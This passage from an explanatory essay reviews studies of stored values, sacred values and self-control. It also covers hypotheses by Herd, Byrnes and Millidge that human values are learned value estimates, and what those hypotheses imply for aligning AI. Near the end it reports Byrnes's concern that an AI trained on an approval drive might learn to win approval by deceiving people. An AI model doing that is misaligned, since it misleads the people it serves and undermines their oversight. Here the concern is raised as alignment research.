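
Suppose saving four lives overall is worth 4 in both cases, and the stored value is −10 for pushing and 0 for flipping a switch. If the brain weights the computed and stored values equally, as the mixture model of the two-step task allows, flipping the switch scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and pushing scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3. These numbers are arbitrary, but they show how an action can seem wrong even to someone who expects it to do more good than harm.

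An experiment that Cushman and colleagues published in 2012 fits this account. Participants performed pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face. Although they knew nobody would get hurt, their blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress. The constriction was greater than when people watched someone else perform the acts or performed harmless actions that took the same physical effort. As with the heavily trained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, changing the outcome did not remove the response to the action.

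The experiment does not show where the aversion came from. Few participants can have fired a gun at someone and suffered for it, so if the aversion came from a stored value, that value would have had to spread from similar actions or from stories. Performing the act may also have made participants vividly imagine an injury, even though they knew the act was harmless. The aversion did not stop them from performing the acts.

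If lying acquires a negative stored value when parents punish it, even a harmless lie should feel uncomfortable. Dishonesty that doesn't feel like lying, such as keeping a mistaken refund, might cause less discomfort. Such a stored value can resemble a moral rule because it doesn't depend on an act's consequences, but a large enough reward should still outweigh it.

### Values people refuse to sell

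Some values seem to have no price. Researchers call a value sacred if people resist trading it for money or other material benefits. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, looked for signs in the brain that people treat such values as rules:

1. In a scanner, 32 people read statements about themselves, from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". Each statement had an opposite.
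2. They saw each of the 62 pairs together and chose the statement that was true of them.
3. After the scan, they learned that they could sell their answers. For each answer they could ask for $1 to $100 or refuse to sell, and a roll of the dice determined whether they got a payment.
4. They signed a document listing their final answers, including any false ones they had accepted money for.

Participants, including 11 who did the task outside the scanner, put a price on an average of 59% of their answers, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%. The researchers treated the answers people refused to sell as sacred. When 28 of the scanned participants answered again 6 to 14 months later, 96% of their sacred answers were the same. People said they had chosen their sacred answers based on right and wrong 73% of the time, compared with 28% for the answers they had priced.

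Berns and colleagues reasoned that if people weighed sacred values like other goods, these values should produce especially high activity in regions such as the vmPFC and striatum. Instead, statements about values that people later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the frontal lobe. Other experiments have linked these regions to retrieving rules and judging right and wrong. The researchers concluded that sacred values affect behaviour through rules rather than through weighing costs and benefits.

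That conclusion depends on inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, which is risky because most regions do several things. The temporoparietal junction, for example, is also active when people think about what others believe. Suppose tasks that involve retrieving a rule are as common as tasks that do not, and a region is active in 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second. If the region is active, the probability that the person is retrieving a rule rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, which is far from proof.

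Berns and colleagues reduced this problem by using the participants' explanations to find regions that were more active for decisions about right and wrong. But participants gave these explanations months after the scan. The activity was also recorded in the first stage, when they were only reading and did not yet know they could sell anything. So the scans can't show that a rule stopped anyone from weighing money against a value.

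The offers were also worth less than their stated amounts. The final payment was the average across all the answers, so if all 62 counted equally, selling one for $100 would have added only about $1.61. Refusing to disown a belief in God for that amount doesn't show that the belief has no price. People were paid to sign a false statement, which may be easier than giving up the value itself.

*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019) found a different pattern. It scanned 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate while they rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Their ratings averaged 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others, and they answered faster for the sacred ones. Sacred values produced less activity than other values did in the dlPFC and the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes the ventrolateral region that was more active in the earlier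 experiment. The two experiments used very different tasks, and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, cautions that such results come from people selected for their extreme views.

People applying a rule would be expected to answer quickly and show low dlPFC activity, and Hutcherson and colleagues' model predicts the same pattern when one option is worth far more than the other. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the scans so far whether people are applying a rule or giving a value enormous weight.

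### Good intentions in daily life

People often act against values they sincerely hold. *The Presence of Real Food Usurps Hypothetical Health Value Judgment in Overweight People* shows this with a real buffet. When overweight and lean people judged pictures of food, health contributed about equally to vmPFC activity in both groups. Within each group, people with a stronger health signal took a larger share of healthy food from the buffet. But the overweight group ate less healthily overall, so valuing health less can't explain the difference between the groups.

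Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues (2025) followed intentions for much longer in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*. Sixty-seven people with alcohol use disorder did the two-step task in a scanner. They then reported on their phones for up to a year, recording how much they drank each day and, every eight days, whether they planned to cut down. They provided usable reports for 272 days on average, and intended to drink less than usual on about a quarter of those days.

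Intentions to drink less had more effect in people who had planned more in the two-step task, although these people did not form such intentions more often. When intending to drink less, the person whose choices were most model-based drank an estimated 2.5 grams of alcohol a day, and the person whose choices were least model-based drank 8.4 grams (a small beer contains about 10). These estimates are well below the group's average of 32 grams a day because they come from a logarithmic scale. The difference between planners and others came mostly from days without any alcohol, which suggests that planners were better at abstaining than at stopping after one or two drinks.

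A stronger model-based signal in the hippocampus also went with more effective intentions, while a stronger signal in the lower striatum unexpectedly went with less effective ones. The signal in the vmPFC made no detectable difference. Intending to drink less had no significant effect on its own, but this doesn't show that intentions were useless. In a statistical model with interactions, that result applies to someone who scores zero on the other measures, who may be quite unlike the average participant.

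Ebrahimi and colleagues controlled for reasoning and working memory, but they did not change how much anyone planned, so some other trait could make people both better at the task and better at keeping resolutions. The study also had no comparison group without alcohol problems.

Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of temptations in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*. For a week, 236 people from the general population answered questions on a phone up to eight times a day. They reported a desire in 72% of the 13,190 responses, and about 40% of those desires conflicted with a personal goal. When there was a conflict, people gave in 56% of the time.

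People were more likely to act on a desire when it was strong, and less likely when it conflicted strongly with a goal. We would expect this if desires and goals both contribute to an option's value. But the main analysis also included times when people reported no desire, and scored those times as zero. Nobody can act on a desire they don't have, so including them must have made the effect of strength look larger.

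Neither people's planning in the two-step task nor two scalp-electrode measures of planning predicted whether they acted on their desires. Impulsivity and compulsivity made no detectable difference on their own. One of the electrode measures seemed to go with better self-control in less compulsive people and worse self-control in more compulsive people, though this also depended on how impulsive they were. These interactions were only just significant (p = 0.033 and 0.037), and adding them did not improve the model enough to justify the extra complexity. They also disappeared when Dück and colleagues looked only at desires that conflicted with a goal, where self-control should matter most.

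These null results are compatible with the drinking study because Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether planning helps people carry out an intention, while Dück and colleagues tested whether people who plan more act on fewer desires overall, including harmless ones. A closer comparison would test whether a conflicting goal holds people back more if they are better at planning.

Both studies relied on what people said about their own goals. Someone may report a goal because she thinks she ought to have it, or because she enjoys thinking of herself as a person who has it. This is part of how the researcher Steven Byrnes explains why people profess values they don't act on. Researchers could check for this by asking people at the start of the week to bet money that they will follow through. Someone who says she wants to drink less but won't bet ten dollars on it may value the idea of cutting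 down more than doing it, though she may also doubt she will succeed.

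## The hypothesis that human values are learned value estimates

If the brain learns to like "freedom" much as it learns to like a tone that comes before juice, then what people call their values may be value estimates in the technical sense. In 2023, three AI safety researchers proposed versions of this idea. They study human values partly because people are an example of a learning system that came to care about things like justice. Their essays rely on existing neuroscience and introspection, and report no new experiments.

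### Herd's critic hypothesis

In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Seth Herd suggests that human preferences largely come from a critic, the part of a reinforcement learning system that estimates future reward. On this view, a person's critic differs from an animal's mainly in having more abstract representations to evaluate. Herd spent about 23 years studying thought with neural network models of the brain, and helped develop Mollick and colleagues' model of dopamine.

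Herd starts from animal experiments. A cue that signals a 50% chance of food produces roughly half as much dopamine as one that guarantees it, as expected if dopamine reflected a critic's estimates. In monkeys, dopamine neurons also respond when the animal is about to find out how much water is coming, even though knowing this doesn't change the odds or the amount. Herd extrapolates from such findings to all human decisions, and then to abstractions. In the extreme version of his hypothesis, when someone says she values freedom, her representation of freedom triggers dopamine release.

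He acknowledges that there are no direct data on this last step. The best animal experiments involve short, easy predictions, and doctors put electrodes in human brains only for treatment. He writes that the other findings are consistent with his hypothesis but do not demonstrate it. Batten and colleagues' later recordings with emotional words do not supply the missing data, because the team did not record from the striatum and the dopamine responses followed no simple rule.

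Even if Herd is right, dopamine would also be a poor measure of how much someone values freedom, because on the standard account it follows changes in the critic's estimate. If the idea of freedom has a value of 0.8 for the woman, dopamine should rise when the idea comes to mind and then return to normal, even though she still values freedom while she thinks about it.

The hypothesis would help explain how people plan for distant or rare rewards. A chess player looks a few moves ahead and then judges the position, without playing out the whole game. Similarly, someone deciding whether to join a campaign may stop thinking ahead at "this would protect journalists", because that outcome already has a value. Herd thinks small subgoals, such as writing a function that solves part of a programming problem, work the same way. Subgoals and lifelong values may differ only in how much value they have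 and in which situations they have it.

If human values are learned value estimates, people still would not be maximising one fixed quantity. Herd notes that dopamine responses adjust to recent experience. Four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never received more than four, but a response only about 40% as large in one that has recently received ten. A person's preferences could therefore depend on the order in which good things happened to her.

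### How Byrnes thinks thoughts acquire valence

*Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes, 2023) describes a similar system in more detail. It proposes that one part of the brain produces a thought, which can include what the person is seeing, remembering and planning, and another part gives the whole thought a valence, a single positive or negative number. Valence here means how much the thought motivates the person, not how pleasant it is, so the thought of fetching a sweater from upstairs can have positive valence even if climbing the stairs is unpleasant.

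A thought with positive valence stays in mind, and if it is a plan, the person will probably carry it out. The brain drops a thought with negative valence and tries another. If "I'll get up" has negative valence, the next thought will probably involve staying in bed. The same action can have positive or negative valence, depending on what the person pays attention to. For example, "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may have positive valence even if "I'll go to that loud, cold gym" has negative valence.

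Byrnes traces all valence back to innate drives, circuits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem that respond to particular situations. These drives make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and he thinks there are probably hundreds more, including some related to compassion, revenge and being liked. When no drive is responding to a thought, the brain uses a learned guess based on the valence of similar earlier thoughts.

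This learning resembles temporal-difference learning, except that the next state can be just the next thought. Suppose the resolution has a valence of 0.6 and the cold gym −0.4, the learning rate is 0.1, and γ is 1. When the thought of the resolution leads to the thought of the cold gym, the resolution's valence changes by 0.1 × (−0.4 − 0.6), falling to 0.5. If she then thinks of the resolution again, the cold gym's valence changes by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.4), rising to −0.31. Just by thinking back and forth between the two, she makes the resolution less appealing and the cold gym less off-putting.

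A concept such as "freedom" is usually only part of a thought. Byrnes proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, much as people judge unfamiliar things by weighing their features. The valence of "freedom" then works as a learned rule of thumb that makes a plan or a possible future more attractive the more it seems to involve freedom.

On this view, liking freedom is not a judgement about anything in particular. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree about specific economic policies, yet "capitalism" has a positive valence for him and a strongly negative one for his friend. The disagreement mostly cancels out because they also disagree about what counts as capitalism. Arguments about such concepts can still change people's minds by making them think of cases where the other side's rule of thumb works well. A supporter of economic freedom might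 mention a baker who can finally open a shop, and an opponent might mention a factory owner who is free to pollute a river.

Rules of thumb work badly for very broad concepts. "Religion" covers everything from ancient Shinto rituals to a Pope-themed trinket from a Vatican gift shop, and these are unlikely to be all good or all bad. Someone with strong feelings about religion may misjudge particular cases, or may keep the rule by deciding that cases that don't fit it are "not really religion". But Byrnes argues that people can't do without such rules, because the brain needs some way to evaluate plans it has never encountered.

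### Millidge on language and culture

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture a larger role in his 2023 account, which he calls speculative. He proposes that values are mainly concepts in a person's model of the world. People learn these concepts largely from language, by predicting what others will say and do, somewhat as a language model learns from text. Reward circuits then attach valence to some of the concepts, and the valence spreads to others with similar representations.

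To see how this could change someone's values, suppose her model represents each concept with two numbers, and her reward circuits give the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. If "justice" is (0.9, 0.1), its value is 0.9, while an unfamiliar policy at (0.1, 0.9) has a value of 0.1. After she hears speakers mention the two together for months, her model may represent the policy as (0.6, 0.5), which raises its value to 0.6. Nothing rewarding has happened and the weights are the same, but she now represents the policy as more like justice. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way, and that this also explains why political opinions with no logical connection tend to go together.

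Byrnes could explain the same change by saying that the thought of the policy kept leading to the thought of justice. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could pair two unfamiliar ideas while both are neutral and then make one valuable. If their representations have become similar, the other should gain value immediately. If value passes only from one thought to the next, the other should not gain any until the person thinks of the two in succession. Wimmer and Shohamy's experiment with pairs of pictures had a similar design, but participants may have thought of the second picture while being paid for the first.

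In Millidge's account, valued concepts can affect behaviour in two ways. A person can ask herself what she should do and follow the answer her culture has taught her to expect, without involving the reward system. The cortex can also send signals to the reward system that make acting on a value rewarding, which strengthens the habit. Millidge expects culture to matter most when people have enough food and safety, because primary rewards then give them little guidance.

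Millidge and Byrnes disagree about what researchers should study. Byrnes concentrates on innate drives, and in *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2026) he still argues that all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from them. Millidge thinks the values people most want to give an AI come from culture, so he considers the cortex and its links to reward more important. But learning to predict a culture's values can't be enough to make someone hold them. An anthropologist may learn to predict which acts a community will call honourable without wanting to do any of them. Something else has to make her care, perhaps the approval of people she likes.

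### Imagining freedom and gaining it

Herd argues that the critic learns to distinguish merely imagining freedom from having a plan that is likely to produce it. Rodents similarly learn that a reward usually follows a red light, but not when there is also a blue light. Without this kind of learning, the woman with the leaflet could stay at home and enjoy thinking about freedom. Herd points out that an animal that could reward itself just by thinking would not survive for long.

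Suppose "freedom" has a weight of 0.8 and "I'm only imagining this" has a weight of −0.8. A daydream about freedom then has a value of 0, while a realistic plan to go to a demonstration has a value of 0.8. The critic could learn the negative weight from prediction errors. If a daydream at first raises the value estimate from 0 to 0.8 and no reward follows, the prediction error is +0.8 when the daydream starts and −0.8 when it ends. The second error can teach the critic that daydreams of this kind don't lead to reward.

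This could work, but nobody has shown that the brain does it for abstract ideas. People also don't fully discount what they imagine. In a study by Dabas and colleagues, volunteers came to like acquaintances more after only imagining pleasant meetings with them.

### Not wanting heroin

A commenter on Herd's essay objected that heroin would strongly excite his reward system, yet he does not want it. He argued that this preference is stored in the actor, the part that selects actions, as a result of everything he has learned. Someone who examined only his reward circuitry would wrongly conclude that he values heroin.

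Herd replied that the critic also evaluates the consequences people expect. Suppose the immediate pleasure of heroin is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance of an addiction worth −30. The total is 10 − 15 = −5, so the critic gives heroin a negative value. If the person doesn't think of the addiction, the total is 10 and he may take it.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating reward and value as the same thing. Heroin's reward is what someone would experience if he took it, while its value is his present estimate, which he can base on films and other people's stories. The objection shows that preferences are not simply whatever the reward system would respond to most strongly, but they could still be estimates.

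Herd conceded that the critic does not control everything. People blink without learning to, and they may act out of habit without evaluating the action. He still considers the critic in charge, "minus generalization errors", because it trained the actor. This exception makes the hypothesis hard to test, since any behaviour that conflicts with the critic's estimates could count as a generalisation error. A useful test would have to measure the critic's estimate before using it to predict a choice.

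### Fighting something one dislikes

Adding up valences seems to give the wrong answer for a thought like "I will fight censorship". If "fight" has a valence of 0.1 and "censorship" has a valence of −0.8, the thought's total is −0.7. For someone who disliked censorship even more, the sum would make fighting it even less attractive. But the people who hate censorship most are usually the keenest to fight it.

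Byrnes answers that "censorship as something I'm fighting" is a separate concept with its own positive valence. He still holds that valence is roughly additive, and says that concepts can be more complex than his simple examples suggest. But he declines to give details because he thinks they would help people build powerful AI much more than they would help make it safe.

Without those details, the answer is unsatisfying. One reader objected that Byrnes seems to choose the concepts afterwards so that the sums give the right result. The answer also has trouble explaining reactions to new phrases. Someone who has just learned that a tax called the "window levy" made people brick up their windows will immediately welcome "the end of the window levy", though she has had no time to learn a valence for that phrase. She seems to understand that ending something reverses its value, which is closer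 to multiplying by −1 than to adding.

Both processes may occur. In Moran and Bar-Anan's experiment with imaginary creatures, people's direct answers reflected what each creature did to a sound, but their reaction times reflected the sound it had appeared with. Byrnes's additive rule fits the reaction times better than the direct answers.

### What people say they value

People often fail to act on values they profess, which seems to conflict with the theory that values are estimates that guide behaviour. Byrnes's explanation is that saying "I'm going to quit smoking" is itself an action with its own valence. A smoker thinks mostly about how he will appear to others and to himself when he says it, but mostly about the cigarette when he wants one.

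Suppose being a person who quits has a valence of 0.6 for him, and going without cigarettes has a valence of −0.9. If he gives 80% of his attention to the first and 20% to the second when he announces his plan, the total is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = 0.3, and he promises to quit. That evening he gives 20% to the first and 80% to the second. The total is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.6, and he smokes. He may have been completely sincere when he made the promise, since only his attention has changed and both valences are the same.

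Byrnes uses "values" for what people say they value when asked, and "desires" for what moves them to act. Someone can therefore value being a good friend and still be a bad one. Byrnes would expect such a person to feel guilty, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If they did none of these things, Byrnes would conclude that they did not hold the value. Herd's claim that values are a critic's estimates is therefore mainly about what Byrnes calls desires.

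The explanation depends on what a person pays attention to, so it can fit any choice if we estimate attention only after seeing the choice. But there is some independent evidence, because instructions to focus on health changed how people chose food.

### Which steps have evidence

Experiments support parts of these accounts, such as dopamine prediction errors and the spread of value through learned links and shared features. But the experiments used pictures, sounds, food and money, and no one has tracked a concept such as freedom as it gained value through these processes.

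The claim that valence keeps or discards each thought is mostly conjecture, because nobody has measured such a signal as thoughts come and go. Research on biased reasoning gives it mixed support. According to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Herd, 2026), a 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues found that the odds of people choosing to read something were nearly twice as high if it agreed with their views. This fits the idea that people turn away from unpleasant thoughts. But in a 2006 experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, people with strong political beliefs spent 25 to 50% longer thinking about arguments they disagreed with, mostly to criticise them. Byrnes could reply that finding fault with an opponent has positive valence, but this is the same kind of answer as the one about fighting censorship.

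It is also uncertain whether all values come from innate drives. Because Byrnes allows for hundreds of drives, he can answer almost any counterexample by proposing another drive. Herd wrote in 2023 that, after much searching, he knew of no hard evidence that curiosity and social approval are primary rewards rather than learned ones. If approval is learned, the chain of learning that leads from food and pain to valuing freedom has one more step.

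Wang (2025), in *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, expresses a similar account in equations. When something innately good or bad happens, every active concept gains some of the event's valence, which can later spread to other concepts. In this model, a concept that passes on valence has less left, whereas in temporal-difference learning a cue can give value to an earlier cue without losing any. Researchers could test the model by looking for this difference. Wang describes the assumptions behind the equations as plausible but unproven, so the equations show what would follow from the account without showing that it is true.

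### What the authors infer for AI

Herd is interested in the critic mainly because people might be able to inspect and edit one in an AI. For example, developers would ask the system to think about human flourishing and then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic. They could also read the critic's output to see how strongly the system would pursue whatever it was thinking about.

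*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes a similar intervention in a thought experiment where a person's brain suddenly gives the moon a very high valence compared with friendship, justice and food. Her plans and her philosophy would gradually come to involve the moon, but Byrnes can't say exactly how. It would be just as hard to predict what an AI would do if it valued "human flourishing" in this way.

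Such an edit would also face the credit assignment problem. A system that is thinking about human flourishing because someone told it to may also be thinking about pleasing that person, and the edit would raise the value of both. Herd lists other problems that his proposal leaves open, including how to decide what we want the system to value and how to stop its values from changing as it learns.

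Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from goals. The genome builds circuits that respond to pain and food, but people form goals such as "get out of debt" from concepts they learn during their lives. This distinction suggests a further difficulty with AI, because developers can choose an AI's reward function without determining what the AI will come to want. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that a future AI that plans with a learned model and evaluates its plans with a critic would be hard to make safe. He thinks such a system would have more in common with the game-playing program MuZero than with language models.

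Byrnes is now investigating whether human social drives could be a starting point for an AI's reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he says nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would produce good motives towards people. One candidate is a drive for approval, but an AI might learn to get approval by deceiving people. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, Byrnes wrote that he has strong concerns about this approach but can't prove it would fail.

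Herd still thinks that predicted reward steers human thought, but his plans for AI have changed. His 2026 research agenda focuses on language models with added human-like abilities, and he now favours making such systems follow instructions, using little or no reinforcement learning to shape their goals. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. If Byrnes is right, an account of how rewards produce human values may apply less to today's language models than to the systems he expects to replace them.
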